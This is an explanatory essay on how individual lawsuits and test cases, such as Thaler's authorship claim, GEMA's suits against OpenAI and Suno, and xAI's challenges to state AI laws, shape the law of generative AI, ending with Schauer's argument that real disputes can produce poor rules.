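# How test cases and selective enforcement shape the law of generative AI

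## How individual cases make law for a new technology

In the United States, much of the law on generative AI comes from individual disputes. Companies released chatbots and image generators before legislatures had written rules for them, and the statutes that might apply deal with copying, fraud or false advertising in general terms. Courts decide whether those statutes cover the new products only when somebody brings a case. In *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) described the case law on the technology as "vanishingly small". Legislatures have done little to fill the gap. Chelle and Ahmad (2026) report in *AI Regulation Report* that 1,080 AI bills were introduced across the country in 2025, most of which did not pass. Yu and Hutson (2026) noted in *Visible to the Court*, a study of federal court opinions, that the country still had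 no federal framework for AI. The people who bring the first cases therefore have unusual influence on the law, as does their choice of defendants.

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Its developer trains it on a large body of existing material. Training adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network until they capture patterns in that material, and the model uses those patterns to generate new content (The Fashion Law, *From ChatGPT to Getty v. Stability AI*, 2026).

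Legal claims tend to concern the training data, the outputs or the marketing. Developers have to copy material to train on it, and novelists, newspapers and record labels have sued over the copying. People may also sue over outputs, such as a picture that resembles a protected one too closely or a chatbot's false statement about a living person. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over an erroneous answer from ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had repeatedly warned users about errors. In *FTC v. Click Profit*, a marketing case from Yu and Hutson's collection, the court found that a business had made false or unsubstantiated claims about using AI to pick profitable products for online sale.

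### Who can bring a case

Private parties bring most of the cases. They can sue only where the law grants a private right of action, which lets them go to court without waiting for the government. They can seek damages or an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages usually compensate for a proven loss, and courts can add punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Copyright law is more favourable to claimants. An owner need not prove that the copier knew of or intended the infringement, and Atkinson and Morrison give the range of statutory damages as $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 for wilful infringement. At the $750 minimum, a developer that infringed 100,000 books would owe $75 million. People whose losses are too small to justify separate suits can combine them in a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone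 in the same position.

Federal agencies can act only in the fields that Congress assigned them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects competition and consumers, and can seek injunctions, restitution and, in some cases, civil penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission sues over false statements to investors, including statements about AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles workplace discrimination. Its case against iTutorGroup over hiring software ended in a payment and mandatory reforms.

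State attorneys general enforce their states' laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and commonly seek injunctions, refunds and civil penalties. These laws apply alongside the federal one unless a conflict prevents both from standing, as the think tank TechFreedom pointed out in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026). A single product can therefore draw a federal case and several state ones. Federal and state criminal prosecutors can obtain fines and are the only claimants who can ask for imprisonment, but they have to show that the defendant broke a written criminal statute.

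### From complaint to appeal

Suppose a photographer in California discovers that the developer of an image generator downloaded her portfolio for training, and that the generator produces pictures very similar to hers. She files a complaint in the federal district court in San Francisco. The complaint sets out the facts she alleges and the laws she believes the developer broke, but it does not legally bind anyone.

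The developer will probably respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then takes the photographer's facts as true and asks whether they would entitle her to anything. If they would not, her claim fails and the court never finds out what the developer did. Claims about AI often fail early for reasons that have little to do with AI. The plaintiff may have sued in the wrong place, lack standing because she cannot point to a concrete injury, or have accepted terms of service that send disputes to private arbitration. Yu and Hutson give the example of *Force v. Facebook*, a suit over Facebook's recommending content connected with terrorist attacks. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim, because this 1996 provision shields online services from liability for what users post. The court therefore never examined whether the recommendation algorithm had caused harm.

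A judge who denies a motion to dismiss decides only that the claim may go on. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit alleging that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, a federal judge in Florida let negligence claims proceed in 2025. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

If the photographer's claim survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. A closely watched dispute over AI training has reached this stage. In April 2025 a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, went to a single judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026)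 reports that in September 2026 parties to the litigation asked him to decide without a trial whether the training was lawful.

A district judge's ruling at any of these stages binds only the parties. Later courts must follow a binding precedent and may follow a persuasive one. A district court's opinion is never more than persuasive, even for other judges of the same court. In June 2025, two judges of the federal district court for Northern California issued opinions two days apart on the use of books for training, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, and the second judge did not have to follow the first.

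If the facts remain in dispute, the case goes to trial. A jury decides who wins and how much the loser pays, but it does not explain its verdict, so later courts have nothing to follow.

Appeals courts set binding precedent. A published decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, binds every federal trial judge in those states and later panels of the same court. A judge in New York may treat it as persuasive. Supreme Court decisions bind all courts on federal law. An appeals court can also undo its own precedent by rehearing an issue *en banc*, before a much larger bench than the usual three judges. Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, reported in June that the Ninth Circuit had agreed to reconsider its five-decade-old test for substantial similarity in this way. The photographer would need that test to show that the generator's pictures are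 too close to hers.

This process is slow. The first federal appeals ruling on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, came six years after the complaint and concerned a non-generative legal search engine, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). State courts have their own trial and appeal levels. The *Walters* ruling came from the lowest level, a county trial court, and binds no other judge in Georgia.

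### Fair use

The photographer's complaint about training would probably depend on fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The Copyright Act lists four factors, and the judge weighs them together.

1. *The purpose and character of the use*, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, that is, whether it gives the work a new purpose or character. The developer would argue that it copied the photographs to extract general patterns, and never to display them.
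2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* Creative work enjoys stronger protection than factual work, which helps the photographer.
3. *The amount and substantiality of the portion used.* The developer copied whole pictures.
4. *The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.* The photographer would try to show that clients who once hired her now use the generator, or that free copying destroys a market in which she could license pictures for training.

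No formula combines the four factors, and Atkinson and Morrison stress that courts have refused to draw bright lines. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers suing them say the companies copy works without a license to make competing products. The first argument mainly concerns the first factor and the second mainly the fourth, so a judge can accept much of both and still have to decide which matters more. Morrison Foerster reported in *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) that a consensus was forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, with sharp disagreement on other issues. The firm has defended OpenAI in copyright suits, so its reading is not neutral. The US Copyright Office was more guarded in May 2025, saying that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not, according to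 EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

### The FTC's power, and the alternative of general rules

Complaints about marketing usually rest on another old law, Section 5 of the FTC Act. It bans "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices, wording broad enough to cover AI products. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* traces this test to a 1983 policy statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

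The FTC's earlier AI work dealt largely with deceptive claims about what AI could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). These cases are relatively easy to prove because the agency can compare the claim with the evidence for it, without having to explain how a model works. Many end in consent orders, which are settlements that bind only the company that agreed to them.

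The FTC can also write a trade regulation rule, which defines particular practices as unfair or deceptive and binds everyone it covers. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, estimates that this takes about seven years. At that pace, if the FTC had started a rule when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, it would finish in late 2029. A policy statement is quicker, but it only explains how the agency interprets its existing powers and is not binding. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed one about AI developers that alter their models' outputs in response to state law, and allowed a month for public comment.

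A legislature can do more than an agency. It can create duties that no existing law contains, and it can choose a starting date so that companies know the standard before they act. A court usually decides whether something a developer did years ago was lawful, based on the evidence that the two opposing sides chose to present. Outsiders can ask to file *amicus* briefs, which are written arguments from people who are not parties, but the judge need not answer them. Stein approved 56 of these briefs in the OpenAI litigation on 6 November 2026. Unlike a legislature, which can let a bill die, a judge with a live dispute has to rule on it unless the parties settle first.

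### How much AI litigation there is

Yu and Hutson searched GovInfo, the federal government's public archive, for court opinions containing "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and kept those in which either term appeared in the first ten pages. After their last search, on 25 April 2026, they had 727 opinions. One author read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. The team developed its categories by hand and had the language model GPT-5 label most of the opinions. They then checked random samples of the labels and found that they agreed closely with those of human readers.

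In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI came up only as a tool used in the litigation. Typically, a party had filed documents written by a chatbot and the judge had objected. The study leaves these opinions out of its figures on technologies and litigants. Of the remaining 342, it classed 44 (12.87%) as generative AI cases, 25 of them from 2025. The true share may be higher, since another 136 opinions mention AI without describing the technology further.

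Corporations were the defendants in 265 of the 342 opinions, about 77%. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 opinions, including 37 class actions, corporations in 138, investors in 23 and government bodies in 21. Corporate plaintiffs sued mostly over intellectual property, and individuals most often under consumer protection law. Lawsuits by writers and musicians against AI developers draw most of the press attention but are a minority even among the 135 intellectual property opinions. In 57 of these, one owner of an AI system was suing another. Only 29 were disputes between the owner of an AI system and people or companies affected by it, such as music publishers whose lyrics went into a model.

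The study also compared its court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up about 15% of the incidents, while discrimination and civil rights disputes made up about 4% of the opinions. Yu and Hutson conclude that the docket depends more on which harms an existing statute recognises than on where AI does harm. For example, a plaintiff alleging discrimination often has to prove intent, which is hard when an opaque algorithm made the decision. The comparison is rough because the two collections categorise their contents differently and a single researcher matched them.

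A count of opinions also misses every dispute that ended before a judge wrote one. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 139 US copyright suits against AI companies on 31 August 2026, up from 57 in the site's count ten months earlier. Its map marks some of them as settled or voluntarily dismissed. The search of federal opinions also leaves out state courts, private arbitration and opinions that refer only to an "algorithm". Assunção's *Beyond Regulation* (2025) draws on a wider range of sources, with 500 AI cases from 39 jurisdictions, including administrative rulings. There too, the largest group, 92 cases, concerned the legal profession's own use of AI, ahead of intellectual property with 56 and governments' use of AI with 49.

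Nobody can count the claims that people never file. Some would cost more to pursue than they could recover. In other disputes, the parties sign a licence instead of going to court. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, keeps a running list of the news publishers that have sued AI companies and those that have signed deals with them. The price of such a deal depends partly on how each side expects a court to rule on fair use, but signing it means that no court will decide that question in their dispute.

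## What makes a lawsuit a test case

A test case is a case that somebody brings, defends or presses to judgment mainly to get a ruling that will govern others. The photographer in San Francisco, who wants money and an end to the copying, does not have one. Suppose instead that an association of photographers looked among its members for the one whose pictures the generator imitates most closely, paid her lawyers, and made sure she was willing to refuse any private settlement. Her lawsuit would be a test case even if her complaint were identical to the San Francisco photographer's.

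A famous American example dates from 1925, when Tennessee had just banned the teaching of human evolution in public schools. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) advertised in newspapers for a teacher willing to stand trial. John Scopes came forward, and his own lawyer, Clarence Darrow, asked the jury to convict him so that a higher court could rule on the ban. The jury convicted him. Two years later, the state's supreme court upheld the ban but threw out the conviction, because the judge had set the $100 fine and Tennessee's constitution required juries to set fines that large. Scopes no longer had a conviction to appeal, so the ACLU could not take the case to the US Supreme Court.

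A test case has facts that isolate one legal question, a sponsor who wants a court to set a rule, and a willingness to refuse a good settlement. The facts matter because judges tend to decide a case on the narrowest ground available. Any side issue gives them a way to avoid the main question, as the fine did in Tennessee. Sponsors therefore look for a claimant whose case has few complications. The two sides may also stipulate facts, meaning they formally agree on them so that nobody has to prove them.

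The sponsor of a test case may be an association, a campaign, a government or the party itself. Sponsors value a settlement differently from ordinary claimants. If a photographer backed by an association has a 40% chance of winning $1 million, her claim is worth about $400,000 before costs, so an offer of $500,000 should tempt her. But if a ruling in her favour would also bring the association's other members $50 million in licence fees, the chance of that ruling is worth a further $20 million to them, which they would lose if she settled privately. American rules of legal ethics leave the decision to settle to the client, whoever pays the lawyer. The association therefore needs a client who shares its aim, or a claim that it can bring in its own name.

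Outsiders can rarely tell whether a party would refuse a good settlement, because offers are usually confidential. They have to infer it from what the party gave up during the lawsuit.

### Cases that resemble test cases

The first case on a question is not necessarily a test case, because the claimant may not care how later cases are decided. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. His suit was among the first of its kind, but he sought damages for harm to his own reputation.

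Bellwether trials are used in mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one drug. The judge picks a few of the suits for early trial so that both sides can see how juries react and estimate what the remaining claims are worth. A bellwether plaintiff should be typical of the group, whereas the ideal plaintiff for a test case is unusually free of complications. The verdict normally binds only the parties to that trial, but it helps the parties settle the other claims.

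The outcome of a class action binds every member who has not opted out, and a settlement can end all their claims without any ruling on the law. A class action becomes a test case only if the people running it pursue a judgment instead of settling.

Strategic litigation is a much wider category that includes any suit with an aim beyond the remedy the plaintiff requests, such as publicity, access to an opponent's internal documents, delay, or pressure on a legislature. Every test case is strategic in this sense, but it needs a judgment to achieve its purpose, which many other strategic suits do not.

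### A claimant seeking a right: Stephen Thaler

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking governments to recognise machines as creators. According to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026), one of Thaler's systems, the Creativity Machine, produced the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* on its own. Thaler applied to register the copyright in 2018, naming the machine as author and himself as owner. He also filed patent applications in several countries for a food container and an emergency light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, coordinated the patent filings under the name Artificial Inventor Project, and lawyers worked on them for free.

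An applicant who only wanted protection would have named himself as the author and left the machine out. Thaler could probably have obtained his registration that way, because the Copyright Office does not normally investigate who made a picture. He gave up the certificate to get an answer about machine authorship, much as a litigant might refuse a good settlement to get a ruling.

Thaler's candour also removed the most difficult factual issue. When a person and a program make a picture together, someone has to decide what the person contributed and whether it was enough. No judge had to decide that here, because Thaler acknowledged in his application that the picture had no traditional human author, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The two sides disagreed only about the law, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him on summary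 judgment in 2023.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Its judges pointed out that the act ties the length of protection to the author's life and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the Creativity Machine. The judges declined to consider this argument because it contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office, the same concession that had made the legal question so clear.

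He then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His question, quoted in Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI*, concerned works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, recommended against hearing it. Outsiders on both sides of the authorship debate wanted the justices to go further and clarify the status of works that are substantially AI-generated, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The Court denied the petition without comment on 2 March 2026.

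Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* stresses that a refusal of this kind is not a ruling on the merits. It leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision in place, binding only in Washington. The patent campaign ended similarly. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result for British patents in 2023. South Africa issued a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the legal standard.

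Thaler's loss settled less than a win would have. If he had won, works made jointly by people and AI would also have been covered, because a law that requires no human contribution doesn't exclude works that have some. His loss establishes only that some human contribution is required, not how much. Most people who use an image generator contribute something by writing prompts, rejecting results, revising and retouching. Jason Allen, who says he entered at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with Midjourney, sued the Copyright Office in Colorado in 2024 after it refused to register the picture. His situation is much more common than Thaler's and much harder to judge. The appeals court in the American patent case likewise noted that it was not deciding whether inventions people make with the help of AI can be patented.

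### An industry seeking a licence fee: GEMA

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, licenses their works in bulk and passes the fees on to them. It has sued two American AI companies in the Munich Regional Court, OpenAI over song lyrics and the music generator Suno over compositions. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that GEMA wants fees for training, for reproducing songs in outputs, and for what users then do with those outputs.

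GEMA chose a handful of hits from its enormous repertoire for each case. The OpenAI suit concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, GEMA argued that ChatGPT could repeat substantial parts of protected lyrics when prompted, and that OpenAI must therefore have trained on them. Very famous songs suit this argument because a model is likely to memorise lyrics that appear all over the internet, and anyone can check the output against the original.

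On 11 November 2025, the court ruled largely for GEMA, finding infringement both in the model and in its outputs. It granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. GEMA also won the right to publish parts of the judgment in the press, which is useful to a claimant that has other AI companies to convince. But the court found that errors the chatbot had introduced into lyrics did not seriously infringe personality rights, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm.

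OpenAI argued that a developer cannot simply remove a song from a finished model. The judges accepted that compliance might be technically difficult but left it to the company to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests this could mean filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno. GEMA had sued on behalf of the composers of six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young" (King, 2026, *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*). Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. The court held that such training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the songs in response to relatively simple prompts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI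 Music Training Infringing*. It treated a memorised song as a copy stored inside the model. Suno had relied on the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically, but the court held that it does not cover such copies.

The parties also argued about American fair use before the German judges, because Suno's training allegedly took place in the United States. In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its own account of the win, GEMA says that the court found breaches of both US and German law. The finding on US law does not bind American courts.

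Neither judgment was final when issued. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Suno must disclose its revenue and pay damages that have not yet been set, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. The company said after the ruling that it was considering an appeal. The appeals matter because a German regional court's decision binds only the parties before it. The Munich judges could refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU copyright law all national courts in the Union must follow.

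GEMA's suits have two of the marks of a test case. GEMA chose its facts carefully, and it wants a precedent because it is a repeat player with many more AI companies to deal with. Its attitude to settlement is less clear-cut than Thaler's, because he could not have accepted any deal that left the machine unrecognised, while GEMA is suing for a licence. According to JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, OpenAI would probably have to accept a licence if the ruling stands. If GEMA accepted a generous offer before then, it would get its money from one company but enter the next negotiation without a higher court's ruling behind it. The suits remain test cases as long as GEMA values that ruling more than the offer.

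### A company seeking to void a statute: xAI in California

A company that objects to a law can break it, wait for the state to act and then defend itself. It can also bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit to block the law before anyone applies it to the company. The defendant is usually the state's attorney general, because constitutional doctrine generally shields the state itself from such suits in federal court.

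xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, brought three such challenges in eight months. It filed the earliest against California on 29 December 2025, as Daily Journal's *Musk's xAI sues to block AI training disclosure law* (2026) reported, three days before the law in question took effect. The law, Assembly Bill 2013, obliges developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics. Among these are the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the material includes copyrighted works or personal information. The duty extends to models released since 2022.

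The company makes three constitutional arguments. It says California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and would be taking its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also says the law is too vague to follow because it never defines terms such as "dataset".

Supporters of both sides treat the dispute as a test case. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, writes that the case could set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, support California on behalf of a nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups. They tell the appeals court that its reasoning, "not merely its result", will shape the constitutional position of AI laws. xAI seems to treat the dispute as a test case too. It posted a short disclosure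 the day after suing, though it could have waited to see whether anyone complained before it sued.

### Ripeness and hypothetical facts

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a person who sues before a law is enforced must show that one exists. A credible threat of injury can be enough for standing. Courts will not rule on a claim that is unripe, meaning that it depends on events that may never happen or on facts that do not exist yet. To assess ripeness, they consider whether the question is fit for decision now and how much hardship a delay would cause. These doctrines allow some pre-enforcement suits because a person facing heavy penalties should not have to break a law to find out whether it is valid.

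On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles found the threat of enforcement against xAI credible enough to give it standing to challenge California's AI training data law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI had disclosed a little and clearly wanted to disclose no more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

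The company still lost its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. To obtain one, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win, and xAI had offered few facts about itself. It argued that the differences between AI companies' datasets are commercially valuable, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique, larger than its rivals', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". Bernal also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

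The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a state to prove that a law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Bernal held that the summaries are probably commercial speech, since they help customers choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny instead, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He thought the record was too thin to tell whether California's law met the second requirement. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

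Much of this vagueness comes from suing early. California has not told xAI that its disclosure is inadequate, so nobody knows what an adequate one would contain or which secret it would expose. AB 2013 sets no penalty, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) expects the state to rely on its general law against unfair competition. The lawyers have to argue about what the state might demand and how the company might answer. xAI makes this harder by withholding the information that would prove its point, although courts can receive trade secrets under seal. Thaler could simplify his case by agreeing that a fact was absent, but xAI's claim depends on facts that it has yet to supply.

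The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question about laws California has not passed. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and the duty to disclose remains in force. Although the appeal concerns only temporary relief, a published opinion on which level of scrutiny applies would set binding precedent for the whole circuit.

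A plaintiff who challenges a law before it is enforced has to wait for a credible threat of enforcement, but can also sue too late. On 27 July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of intimate body parts that were not in the original picture. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation and was to take effect on 1 August. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September, chiefly because the company had waited about three months after the law's passage to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and the company appealed the same day.

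### What changed in Colorado without a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for instance in hiring. The act defined such discrimination as treating people less favourably because of characteristics such as race or sex. It exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

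xAI sued Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, on 9 April. The company raised six constitutional claims, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises along with the court's docket. It said that the act burdened AI development and pushed developers to promote Colorado's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. The exception for diversity, in its view, wrote discrimination into the law.

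On 24 April the US Department of Justice joined the suit on xAI's side. In December 2025 President Trump had issued an executive order telling the department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that efforts to override those laws through Congress had failed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls the intervention the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The department argued that companies could avoid liability only by adjusting their systems to even out results between groups, and that a law against discrimination would therefore make them discriminate. Its entry into the case did not depend on the judge's discretion, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal protection case that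 the Attorney General certifies to be of general public importance.

The parties also asked the court that day to put everything on hold. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. His order bars Weiser from enforcing the act, or opening an investigation, over anything that happens up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law. Chung explained that a pause would save the parties money and harm nobody, and he expressed no view on the constitutional questions.

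The order's wording does not limit the pause to xAI, although Jenner & Block describes it as an agreement about enforcement against that company. The pause also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.

Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and it became law on 14 May. The new act replaces the duty of care with duties to notify and explain. A business must tell people when it uses a covered system to help make an important decision about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the business must describe the system's role and let them correct wrong personal data. IAPP reported in November 2026 that these duties begin on 1 January 2027 and that the earlier act was never implemented.

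This rewrite began before xAI sued. A state working group published a proposal for a narrower law on 17 March, more than three weeks before the lawsuit, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. The legislature also faced the June start date. The suit and the Justice Department's support for it may have hurried lawmakers or helped those who wanted less regulation, but the size of that effect is unclear from the dates alone. Weiser was "already skeptical" of the act, according to Jenner & Block, so he had little reason to fight for it.

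By mid-November the docket showed no ruling on any of the six claims and no request for an injunction. The state was still working on its rules after a hearing on an interim draft on 26 October. Weiser's department had said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" in the first months, while businesses adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the department later, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

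The court may never reach the original claims. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy group that supports state regulation, notes that the rewrite removed many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of the claims moot. Federal courts dismiss moot claims, which are those that no longer matter to the parties' rights. xAI would then be free of the duties it objected to, but another state could impose the same duties without contradicting any precedent. So far the Colorado suit has worked as strategic litigation. It will become a test case in substance only if xAI or the Justice Department amends its complaint and insists on a judgment about the new law.

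### A defendant who never volunteered

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's written policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund, offering a C$200 coupon instead. Moffatt declined it and went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims in British Columbia.

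Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. It heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and given when the customer used it, the chatbot was probably not generative. Even so, lawyers around the world have since cited the decision as authority that a company is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes.

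*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not meet the definition of a test case, however often people cite it, because neither side sought a rule for others. Moffatt wanted a refund, and Air Canada could have avoided the ruling for less than a good lawyer charges for an hour. The airline itself isolated the general question by choosing a defence that went far beyond one fare. The dispute would have become a test case if the airline had gone to a higher court to establish its point, or if a consumer group had taken up the passenger's side. A lawsuit can become a test case even when the defendant is reluctant, as in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a start-up that had already closed down ended up fighting the first federal appeal on AI training.

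## How the facts of the first cases shape the rule

The sponsor of a test case looks for unusually clean facts. Most other early cases reach court because somebody had a grievance and enough money to sue. Nobody checks in either situation whether the dispute resembles the ones that will follow. Later courts then apply the judge's reasoning to products that did not exist when the case was decided.

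Lawyers in common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law by deciding disputes, have traditionally seen this as a strength. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1870 that the merit of the common law was that it decided the case first and worked out the principle afterwards.

### Schauer's argument

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that having a real dispute to decide tends to make the resulting rule worse.

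He starts from the fact that a court's reasons are broader than its decision. If a judge awards damages to a customer because a shop left a wet floor unmarked, the reason applies to every unmarked wet floor. Once later courts have to take that reason seriously, the judge has in effect made a rule for all such floors. A sensible rule-maker would therefore consider the whole range of wet floors and choose the rule that gives the best results overall.

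Schauer thinks judges are badly placed to do this, because they see one dispute in great detail and can only imagine the others. Psychologists have found that people estimate how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Someone who buys insurance the week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another one. A judge may likewise overestimate how closely future disputes will resemble the present one. Knowing about the problem may not help much because of anchoring, a related effect in which people who start from one example or number adjust too little from it, even after a warning.

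The judge also has to pick a winner. Most judges want the deserving party to win, and they often adopt whichever rule produces that result most directly. This does no harm if the case is typical, but a rule that suits an unusual case will work badly in many later ones. A judge could rule narrowly, or even let the wrong party win for the sake of a better rule, but Schauer thinks this is less common.

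Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, from 1964. An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city official over errors in a newspaper advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that public officials can win a libel suit over their official conduct only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court had almost no experience with libel, and the facts were extreme, since a powerful official was using the suit to punish supporters of the movement. Schauer argues that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for a libel rule for public figures, though he does not say the one they wrote is wrong. He points out that no other country adopted it in the following forty years.

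In a more ordinary example, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court set standards for expert witnesses. The expert blamed a tyre failure on faulty design and manufacture, although the tyre was bald and badly repaired. The justices had no serious data on how many experts were as unconvincing as this one.

Schauer admits that his examples may be unrepresentative, and offers them only as proof that the problem exists. His psychological evidence is also indirect. He cites research by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich in which an initial figure influenced the damages that judges awarded. But choosing a sum of money is different from writing a rule while two sets of lawyers point out its consequences. Schauer replies that the vivid examples in such experiments also gave people some useful information, and they still made mistakes.

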